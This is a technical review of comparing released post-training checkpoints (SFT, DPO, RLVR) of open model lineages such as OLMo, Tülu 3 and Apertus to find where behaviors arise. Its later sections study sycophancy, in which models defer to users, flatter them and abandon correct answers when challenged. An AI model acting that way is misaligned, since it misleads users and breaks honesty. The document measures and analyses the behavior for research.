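# Comparing Released SFT, Preference-Tuning and RL Checkpoints to Find Where Assistant Behaviors Arise

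## The stages of post-training and what a comparison of checkpoints measures

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, a sequence of shorter stages, then turns the base model into a chat assistant that answers users, follows instructions and refuses some requests. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point during this process. The checkpoints that lead from a base model to one released model form a lineage.

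Most developers release only the final model, or the base model and the final model. A few release the checkpoint from every stage, often with the training data, so outsiders can run the same test on each checkpoint and look for the stage at which a behavior appears. Researchers have done this for agreeing with a mistaken user, refusing requests, overstating confidence and writing at length, among other behaviors. Finding what caused the behavior is harder than finding the stage, because the developer changes several things at once between checkpoints. The behavior may come from the stage's data, from its training objective, or from earlier training whose effects the stage only brought out.

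### From web text to an assistant

Pretraining, by far the largest stage, runs the network over trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Pretraining took 90 to 95 percent of the computation used to train the OLMo 2 base models and used about 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95 percent of them from the web.

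Mid-training takes the remaining 5 to 10 percent. It keeps the same objective but uses better data: the best of the web pages, academic papers, question-and-answer sites, and synthetic mathematics written to fill gaps in the model's skills. For the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters (7B), Ai2 ran this stage three times with the data in different orders, then averaged the three sets of weights to produce the base model.

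A base model has therefore already been trained on some text that resembles an assistant's. The OLMo 2 mid-training pool holds 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes adding instruction data and written-out reasoning to mid-training to prepare the model for post-training, then adding another stage to lengthen the text it can handle. A behavior that appears right after the first post-training stage could have come from this earlier material.

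Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually opens post-training. The developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, D is the dataset, x is a prompt and y is its example response. The response has |y| tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is all the tokens before it. π_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. The model is trained to predict every token of the example response, so it learns the response's tone, length and layout along with its content. The loss contains no information about which other responses would have been worse.

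Preference tuning supplies that information. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). The lineages here mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

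The chosen response is y_c and the rejected one is y_r. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the checkpoint from which the stage starts. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given departure from the reference. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair. Training then widens the gap between the two logarithms. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Any regular difference between chosen and rejected responses can change the model's behavior, even if nobody intended it. For example, if chosen responses tend to be longer, the model can learn to write longer responses.

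*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used a variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response, to reduce that length bias. Tülu 3 is another Ai2 model family, and OLMo 2's recipe was based on it. For each prompt, the team drew four responses from a pool of 22 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring response as the rejected one. OLMo 3 instead uses delta learning, which takes every chosen response from a stronger model and every rejected one from a weaker model, so that each pair reflects the difference between the two models.

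Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) closes the Tülu 3 recipe. The model writes a response, a program checks it, and the update makes successful responses more likely. The objective, this time a quantity to maximize, is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big], \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

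The response y now comes from the model itself, v is the checking program's reward, and α is its size (10 in Tülu 3). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving. Tülu 3 used just under 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. In practice, the reward also included a penalty of 10 for any response that reached the length limit before it ended.

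The "RL stage" can be a quite different treatment from one model lineage to another. Walsh and colleagues changed the optimization algorithm for the 1B and 32B models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues also extended that stage to general chat, where no program can determine whether a response is correct.

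### Lineages with public stages

Few model lineages have openly released checkpoints from every stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chat models respond to dialect, used ten such lineages from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr families, counting each model size separately. The order of stages given below for the Swiss Apertus models follows the developers' reports, *Apertus* (2025) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), and *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which tested the 8B model at each stage.

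| Lineage | Stages after the base model, in order | Public material besides the stage checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B, 70B, 405B) | SFT → DPO → RLVR | All post-training data and code. The base is Meta's Llama 3.1, with open weights and closed pretraining data |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B, 32B) | SFT → DPO → RLVR (three rounds at 13B) | Pretraining, mid-training and post-training data, code, training logs, thousands of checkpoints from within base training |
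| OLMo 3 Think (7B, 32B) | Think SFT → Think DPO → RLVR | Data for every stage from pretraining on, code, logs |
| OLMo 3 Instruct (7B, 32B) | Think SFT → Instruct SFT → Instruct DPO → RLVR (the 7B order) | As for Think |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning directly on the base, in separate runs for math, code, instruction following and a general mix | As for Think, with prompts that Ai2 checked against the pretraining and mid-training data |
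| Apertus (8B, 70B) | SFT → alignment to preferences and a charter of values | Data and the scripts of the post-training pipeline |
| Apertus 1.5 (8B, 70B) | SFT → RLVR → DPO → charter alignment (8B only) | Data and training details |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | SFT → preference tuning | Checkpoints on both sides of preference tuning, which Kou and colleagues compared |

Unusually, Apertus 1.5 runs reinforcement learning before DPO. The project's Hugging Face account, swiss-ai, offers the SFT, RLVR and DPO checkpoints of the 8B model as separate downloads. At 70B, the developers stopped after DPO and released that checkpoint as the final model, so two models with the same name ended post-training at different stages. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* describes the version 1.5 base models as continued pretraining of version 1.0, with 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion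 for the 70B.

The three OLMo 3 routes are sibling routes, meaning different post-training paths from the same base model. We can therefore compare checkpoints across recipes as well as between stages of one recipe.

### Llama 3.1, and Tülu 3 as its sibling

For each size of Llama 3.1, Meta released a base model and an instruct model but no intermediate checkpoints. Comparing the two measures the total change from post-training but cannot show how much each stage contributed. Kou and colleagues therefore excluded such pairs when they studied where chat models pick up their preference for Standard English. The comparison can also miss a change entirely if one stage increases a behavior and the next reduces it again.

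Tülu 3 starts from the same Llama 3.1 base weights and has public intermediate checkpoints, so we can see changes that a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would miss. The 8B model's average score on six safety tests was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Its final score is above the 75.2 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the Tülu recipe produces a safer model by this measure. With only the final checkpoint, we would not know that the score had been higher after SFT and fell in the later stages.

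The scores of Tülu 3's intermediate checkpoints don't show what Llama 3.1 Instruct's missing ones would have scored. Lambert and colleagues used different data, and they place Meta's recipe among those that have moved toward several rounds of training and several algorithms. Comparing the two final models supports a weaker inference. If two models trained from the same base end up with the same behavior, it may come from the base or from anything the two recipes share. Any difference in their behavior comes from the recipes. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts about less famous subjects, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 20.2 and Tülu 3 8B scored 29.1, although both started from the same base model. At 70B the scores were 46.4 and 46.5.

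The two post-training routes are also not fully independent. Llama 3.1 models wrote some of the responses in Tülu 3's preference data, so Tülu 3 could have learned some habits from them.

### The stage effect

Let B(k) be the score of some behavioral test on the checkpoint after stage k, with B(0) for the base model. The stage effect is

$$\Delta_k = B(k) - B(k-1)$$

and the stage effects of a lineage add up to the whole change from base to final model. The arithmetic always works, which makes it easy to forget how little it assumes. It is bookkeeping on one sequence of checkpoints.

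*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests recall within a prompt across OLMo 2 7B checkpoints. Each trial lists several pairings of a name with a task, adds distracting text, and then asks for the task that belongs to one of the names. The trial counts as a failure if the model gives its highest score to a wrong task. Over 400 trials, the base model failed 194 times, the SFT checkpoint 58 times, the DPO checkpoint 49 times and the final model 48 times. The stage effects are −136, −9 and −1, so SFT accounts for 93 percent of the total reduction of 146 failures.

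Sampling error alone limits how small a change these counts can reveal. If the trials are independent draws, the counts of 58 and 49 each have a standard error of about 7, and their difference has one of about 10, so the drop of nine at DPO could be due to chance. The drop of 136 at SFT is more than ten times its standard error, which is too large to be explained by sampling error. If all checkpoints answered the same trials, a paired analysis would be more precise.

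Ravulapalli and Chadha call these comparisons observational and warn that they do not isolate the effect of an individual training objective, so the 136 has several possible explanations. The imitation loss may have taught the model to look up pairings. The SFT data may contain many prompts that require this lookup. Or the base model may have held most of the necessary information and lacked only practice in answering direct questions. Ravulapalli and Chadha also fitted a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the right answer from the model's internal activations, and its results give some evidence on the last possibility. Its recorded accuracy was 0.787 on the base model and 0.953 at SFT, so the information was partly there beforehand and became easier to read. They decline to say which stage formed the underlying representation. The study covers one lineage and one seed, and its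 public package does not include the raw trials behind the four counts.

The result also applies only to recall. In the same lineage, Walsh and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers a checkpoint's chat responses to those of a fixed competitor, with a correction for length. The rate rose most with DPO, from 10.2 percent after SFT to 27.9 percent, and reached 29.1 percent after RLVR. Reinforcement learning barely changed recall in OLMo 2 7B, but in the OLMo 3 RL-Zero run on code, Ravulapalli and Chadha saw accuracy on a ten-pairing version of the recall test fall from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. That run started from a different base model, skipped SFT and DPO, and rewarded only working code.

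A small effect from a later stage also needs careful interpretation, because earlier stages may have left little room for the score to improve. RLVR did not raise Tülu 3 70B's score on school mathematics, and Lambert and colleagues attribute this to the model having already reached 93.5 percent.

Nor does B have to be a count of outputs. Kou and colleagues looked at the update directly, by taking two replies with the same content and asking which of them a stage made more likely. For a reply y to a prompt x they compute

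$$u_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)}$$

where π_k is the model after stage k, π_{k−1} the model just before it, and |y| the number of tokens in the reply. After post-training the models answered nearly everyone in Standard English, so an output score showed users treated alike. The log-ratio showed something else: after an adjustment for how likely each reply was beforehand, DPO in all ten lineages favored matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. Two measures of one stage can disagree, and both can be right.

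### What changes along with the stage

Between two neighboring checkpoints, a developer normally changes the data, the models that wrote the data, the objective, and the amount of training. The two stages also necessarily start from different weights and come at different points in the sequence, and they may use different prompt formats. Any of these differences could explain an effect attributed to the stage, and for most of them there is some measurement of how much they can matter.

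Data can matter a great deal even when the training objective stays the same. Lambert and colleagues reran the SFT stage of Tülu 3 8B with parts of the data mixture removed, and released the resulting checkpoints. Without the safety data, the safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while scores for most other skills hardly changed. Without the synthetic data aimed at specific skills, the score for following precise instructions fell from 72.8 to 53.6. The safety result is therefore better attributed to SFT on safety examples than to SFT in general.

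The amount of training can reverse the sign of an effect. In an early experiment, the same team started from an SFT checkpoint with an average benchmark score of 55.7 and ran length-normalized DPO on a single preference dataset. One pass over the data raised the average to 57.3, while three passes with the same learning rate and β lowered it to 53.4. A researcher comparing only the SFT checkpoint and the three-pass model would have reported that DPO lowers benchmark scores.

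The sources of the training data change from stage to stage and between sibling models. Karouzos and colleagues list them for OLMo 3 7B, whose Think and Instruct routes each include an SFT stage with the same loss but largely different data. The Think route's SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route's used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, with the reasoning removed and function calling (requests to outside software) added.

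The Think and Instruct SFT stages also start from different checkpoints. Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so its stage effect is B(Instruct SFT) − B(Think SFT). Subtracting the base model's score instead would attribute the combined effect of both rounds of fine-tuning to Instruct SFT. The choice of baseline can change the sign of the effect. For example, the model's outputs are less varied after Instruct SFT than in the base model, but more varied than in the Think SFT checkpoint.

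Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on school mathematics from both a DPO checkpoint and the SFT checkpoint before it. Both runs could reach the same reward on the training problems, but the one from SFT had to move further from its reference model, and starting from the stronger checkpoint usually gave better results on held-out tests. The effect of RLVR measured after DPO, as in OLMo 2, is therefore not the effect it would have had in place of DPO or earlier in the pipeline, as in Apertus 1.5.

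Prompt format can confound a comparison of checkpoints because post-trained models are trained with a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and a base model may never have trained on it. Some sycophancy studies still test base models in chat format. Laubrock gave the base and post-trained checkpoints an identical plain prompt and labeled every comparison across formats as confounded. He also excluded from his statistical comparisons any condition in which a model put less than 30 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers, since a score computed from such a small share is weak evidence about the judgment he wanted to measure.

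Checkpoints can also differ because of accidents in training. *Apertus 1.5* reports that, after the release, its developers investigated a regression at the final alignment stage. The cause was not the training method but inconsistent settings for the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in the DPO run and the run after it. A before-and-after test could not have distinguished between these two causes.

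### One run per stage

A released lineage contains one training run per stage, which gives no estimate of how much the result would vary with a different random seed. Lambert and colleagues measured this variation for Tülu 3's SFT stage by repeating it with five seeds at 8B and three at 70B. The 8B averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. The 70B averages were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, a spread of 2.6 points from the seed alone. By comparison, DPO later raised the 70B average by 3.6 points, and RLVR left it unchanged.

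A narrow behavior can vary much more between runs than an average over a dozen benchmarks. Kou and colleagues ran DPO four times from the released OLMo 2 1B SFT checkpoint, with 60,000 added pairs that favored replying in the user's dialect. On a scale where 1 means that replies differ as much as the users' own requests do, the gain over the control was 0.090 in one run and 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027 in the others. All four runs showed a gain, but anyone who had only the first would have overstated its size by a factor of three or more.

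Selecting checkpoints by their scores adds a bias to the noise. For each size, Ai2 released the best of its SFT runs as the official Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. For RLVR, it evaluated the model every 40 to 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best development scores. A checkpoint chosen this way probably scores a little higher than its recipe usually produces. If so, comparing checkpoints somewhat overstates the effect of SFT on the benchmarks used for selection and somewhat understates the effect of DPO. Scores can also influence the recipe itself. OLMo 2 13B went through three rounds of RLVR because the team was disappointed with its mathematics results after the first. The bias should be weaker for behaviors that weren't used for selection, such as flattery, though it will still partly affect those that correlate with benchmark scores.

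### Crossing data with objective

To separate the effect of a stage's data from that of its objective, one has to vary each while holding the other fixed. The smallest design that does this for SFT and DPO has four cells, all starting from the same weights.

| | Imitation objective (SFT) | Preference objective (DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Data of the SFT stage | The released SFT checkpoint | Empty: DPO on pairs whose chosen responses are the SFT examples |
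| Data of the preference stage | Empty: SFT on the chosen responses alone | The released DPO checkpoint |

Write Y(d, o) for the behavior after training on data d with objective o, with S for the SFT data and P for the preference data. The two filled cells give one difference, which splits as follows:

$$Y(P,\text{DPO}) - Y(S,\text{SFT}) = \big[Y(P,\text{DPO}) - Y(P,\text{SFT})\big] + \big[Y(P,\text{SFT}) - Y(S,\text{SFT})\big]$$

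The first bracket is the effect of changing the objective with the data fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the data with the objective fixed. Both contain Y(P, SFT), which no released lineage includes, so we know only their sum. We would also need the other empty cell to learn whether the two effects add or whether the preference data act differently under DPO than under SFT.

A strict comparison starts all four runs from the same checkpoint. A released lineage supplies only one such run, because its SFT checkpoint was trained from the base model and its DPO checkpoint from the SFT checkpoint. It fills only the top left cell if the common starting point is the base model, and only the bottom right cell if it is the SFT checkpoint. The other three runs have to be new, and each needs several seeds before a difference between cells means much.

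Existing studies cover parts of the design. Lambert and colleagues' removal of data from the SFT mixture is a comparison within the left column, as is a training study by Laubrock. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on the same 20,000 conversations each time and varied only a small set of added examples, which were judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a text. Adding about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made them systematically wrong on chat messages. Kou and colleagues' altered preference pairs belong to the right column, as do the reruns of DPO in OLMo 3 that researchers used to study sycophancy.

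Comparisons along a row, which keep the data fixed and change the training method, are rarer and harder to make fair. SFT on the chosen responses discards the rejected ones, so it uses only half the data. This matters in delta learning, where the model learns from the difference between the two. DPO on the SFT examples requires someone to add rejected responses, and their choice determines what difference the model learns from.

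Reinforcement learning makes checkpoint comparisons even harder to interpret, because the model writes its own training text. Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same prompts and a reward model trained on preference data. PPO scored slightly lower on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The responses that shaped the weights still differed between the two methods. For RLVR, researchers could partly control for this difference by saving the responses that earned a reward during the run and training the starting checkpoint to imitate them. If the imitating model showed the same behavior, training on that text would be enough to explain it.

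## Sycophancy: studies that place its origin at different stages

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. For several years, the usual explanation was preference tuning. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues showed that five leading assistants were sycophantic, then looked for a cause in data where people chose between two responses. Whether a response matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which one people chose. Both people and the preference models trained on their choices sometimes favored a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training a model on such preferences should therefore make it more likely to agree with users.

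*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over where sycophancy begins. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference training of the time, neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in the larger base models of Google's PaLM family and found that instruction tuning increased it. The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

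Three studies from late 2026 used public checkpoints to test which training stage sycophancy arises in. They also disagree, but they report enough detail for us to work out some of the reasons.

### Three benchmarks at every stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three existing benchmarks on the checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Tülu 3 8B and the Instruct route of OLMo 3 7B.

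The first, SycEval, tests whether a model abandons a correct answer. The model answers 500 school mathematics questions and 500 medical ones. For each correct answer, a second model writes rebuttals that argue for a wrong one. The rebuttals come in four strengths, from a plain contradiction to a citation of an invented paper. The tested model receives each rebuttal twice, once as a reply to its own answer and once in a new conversation where the rebuttal comes before the question. The score is the share of these trials that end in an incorrect answer.

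The second benchmark is Perez's opinion test. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so 50 percent is neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, measures how far a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice. A judge model marks whether each response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise. Some prompts are Reddit posts whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong.

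| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

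Yang and colleagues compared the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of three models on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-tuned one. Preference tuning raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The researchers conclude that pretraining and SFT largely establish sycophancy and that preference tuning plays a secondary role.

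The 92 percent figure is limited evidence that sycophancy arises in SFT, because it includes any sycophancy already present in the base model. On SycEval, SFT lowered the score in all three families, so a high ratio there cannot mean that SFT created the behavior. On the opinion test, OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint reached 85 percent of the final score, but the base model had already reached 77 percent. The stage effects were +8.0 for SFT, +2.2 for DPO and +11.7 for RLVR, so more than half of the rise came in the last stage, after preference tuning.

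That RLVR rise appeared in all three parts of the opinion test and was largest on political questions, where the score went from 75.2 to 93.0. Yang and colleagues discarded answers without a clear stance, but the number they kept hardly changed between OLMo 3 checkpoints, so this filter cannot explain the rise. Tülu 3's RLVR stage added only 1.5 points, though its score also had less room to rise. That stage used mathematics and checkable instructions, while OLMo 3's RLVR stage also included general chat, which could have rewarded agreement. Nobody has rerun OLMo 3's stage without the chat prompts to test this.

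The count of four out of nine also depends on which measures go into the ELEPHANT average. Yang and colleagues averaged four of the seven they collected. One they left out is how often the model avoids direct guidance on the Reddit posts, which DPO raised from 65.8 to 83.9 percent in OLMo 3 and from 67.2 to 82.8 percent in Tülu 3. Averaging all seven changes DPO's effect on Tülu 3 from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 1.5, and the count becomes five out of nine. The effect is small either way, and the large increases in validation came at SFT, which supports their broader point that preference tuning is not the main source of social sycophancy in these models.

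The measured effect of SFT also depends on which checkpoint it is compared with. In OLMo 3, the change from the base model includes Think SFT as well as Instruct SFT. SmolLM3 has a public mid-training checkpoint between base and SFT. The model's SycEval score was 65.9 at the base, 24.5 after mid-training and 53.4 after SFT, so SFT lowered sycophancy relative to the base model but more than doubled it relative to the mid-training checkpoint.

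### Data volume and activation scores

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for a cause. They ran each final model twice on 450 items from the opinion test, once with the item ending in the answer letter that agreed with the user and once with the other letter. The average difference in the model's internal activations between the two cases gave them a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how far samples from each training dataset pointed along this direction, setting zero at the average for all the training data they sampled.

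SFT and preference data scored about equally. The averages were 0.052 for SFT and 0.066 for preference data in OLMo 3, 0.014 and 0.001 in Tülu 3, and 0.025 for both in SmolLM3. But the SFT stages used about 17 times as many examples in OLMo 3, 7 times as many in Tülu 3 and 43 times as many in SmolLM3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophantic text during SFT.

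This argument suits SFT better than DPO. SFT imitates its examples, so their average content matters. DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, which can be consistent even when both have a low average score. Yang and colleagues found that chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three families. By their measure, the preference data therefore favored sycophancy, but we cannot tell how strongly by counting examples.

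The direction may also capture something other than sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested it by adding it to the activations while each model answered 20 prompts, such as a request for praise of a poor wedding toast. At the strongest setting, a judge's sycophancy score out of 100 rose by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 (standard error 3.4) for OLMo 3. Subtracting the direction lowered OLMo 3's score by 11.0 points. On multiple-choice items, strong steering made the models answer "Agree" even when the user's position was to disagree.

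The top-ranked datasets raise the same doubt. In OLMo 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems about invented people. A typical problem is to calculate how much weight a farmer's cows have gained, and the response simply solves it. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring datasets tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track those features.

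The method also cannot score reinforcement learning data, because developers released the prompts but not the responses that the model wrote during training. It therefore cannot explain the largest rise on OLMo 3's opinion test. Preference-tuned frontier models wrote much of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy that a model picks up at SFT could have started in another company's preference tuning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

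### Deference and capitulation

Yao and colleagues treat deference and capitulation as separate behaviors. A model defers when it moves toward an answer that someone states in the prompt, and it capitulates when it gives up an answer it has already given after the user objects.

They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters: every stage of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, and the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets. To measure deference, they showed each question with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and read the probability that the model gave to each letter. Three quantities describe the result:

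$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \text{gap}(s)=\log\frac{p(\hat a\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}(s)$$

Here â is the model's answer to the plain question, x is the option named in the added sentence s, p₀ is the probability without s, and p(·|s) is the probability with it. The gap is the lead of â over x without s, and the push is how much s reduces that lead. A flip means x becomes the top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the gap.

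Suppose a base model gives the correct answer C a probability of 0.60 and the wrong answer B 0.15. The odds favor C by 4 to 1, and the log-odds are about 1.4. A sentence favoring B that lowers the log-odds by 2 divides the odds by about 7.4, so B now leads and the answer flips. After post-training, the same model might give C 0.96 and B 0.02, for odds of 48 to 1 and log-odds of about 3.9. The same shift leaves C ahead by 6.5 to 1. A researcher who counted only flips would call the post-trained model more resistant, though the sentence shifted the log-odds by the same amount in both models.

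Real models differ in this way. Yao and colleagues call the initial lead firmness, and post-training multiplied its median by about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. In OLMo 2, firmness grew at SFT, DPO and RLVR on all four datasets. In Tülu 3, it grew at SFT and DPO and then stayed level. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, barely changed, and in OLMo 2 it rose only from 56 percent at the base to 57 percent at the end. The widening gap between confidence and accuracy is a calibration problem. Scale did not have the same effect as post-training, since the 70B Llama 3.1 base model was less firm than the 8B instruct model.

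Every base model showed deference. Yao and colleagues ranked the added sentences by how far they pushed each model, then compared ten pairs, such as a claim from a professor and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The same source had the larger effect on the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases across the lineages and datasets, so the ranking of sources was mostly in place before post-training.

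Deference in the base models was small in absolute terms, however. Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim, so much of that effect is priming by the letter itself. Beyond this priming, a professor or the user added only about one logit (one unit on the log-odds scale used here) in the base models. This rose to between two and four logits in the released checkpoints of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed near the base level in Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. The ranking therefore came from pretraining, though in some recipes most of its strength came from post-training.

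Yao and colleagues tested capitulation by having the user reply to the model's first answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the correctly answered questions into fifths by firmness. The three measurable base models gave up at most 20 percent of their answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the firmest. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 percent of the firmest. Tülu 3 capitulated most after SFT, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, capitulation increased with each stage after SFT, but the effect of SFT itself is unknown because the base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

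The result for base models depends on what the user says. When the user's second message named a wrong answer, Llama 3.1's base model switched to it on about half of the questions, regardless of its confidence in its original answer. Post-trained models switched on 61 to 100 percent of questions, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 always abandoned even its most confident answers, at every training stage. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model weighing evidence would move less when it was more confident in its answer. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of its most confident answers.

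To check whether the chat template produced these differences, Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint with and without it. For most base models, the template moved median firmness by less than half a logit. Llama 3.1's base model lost up to 1.3 logits, and no push changed by more than that. The extra firmness of OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct remained in plain text, but part of Qwen2.5's and Mistral's appeared only in chat format. The reported control covers the one-turn measurements, but every model used the chat template in the two-turn test, so the usual doubt about testing base models in chat format remains there.

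The distinction accounts for part of the older dispute. Perez and Wei measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt, which is deference, and found it in base models. Yang and colleagues' opinion scores are consistent with this, since all three base models sided with the user 71 or 72 percent of the time. Two other studies from 2026 still point to different stages. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a sycophancy direction early in OLMo 3's pretraining that persisted in the post-trained model. Gupta and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts for base and instruct models of five families and concluded that susceptibility to these cues comes from alignment tuning. Both findings could be right, because a representation can form long before it has much effect on answers.

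### How much a model yields, and on which questions

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) traced sycophancy back into pretraining by measuring 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. Each trial begins with a short first-person account of an action, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint would face pressure on the same verdict. Each item runs once with "wrong" as that verdict and once with "acceptable". The user then disagrees, agrees, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

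Their main measure of capitulation subtracts the changes of verdict that happen without pressure:

$$S_{\text{op}}=\tfrac12\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing})-\text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big]$$

The sum runs over the two planted verdicts r, and flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from the planted one. In OLMo 3 7B, this score rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, when Ai2 introduced instruction data. Deference in the same conversations rose from 0.21 to 0.43, and capitulation to bare challenges rose 2,000 steps later. Deference to an opinion given together with the question did not change.

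Part of the jump comes from the neutral condition. Before mid-training, the model abandoned the planted verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark, so it held that verdict only weakly. The reported figures imply that the flip rate rose by about 0.21 under opposition and fell by about 0.14 after the neutral remark, which together make up the rise of 0.35. Mid-training thus made the model more likely both to keep an answer when nobody objected and to give it up when somebody did. Huang and Cai saw the jump with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. With the chat template, the early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension check, so there is no comparable measurement in that format.

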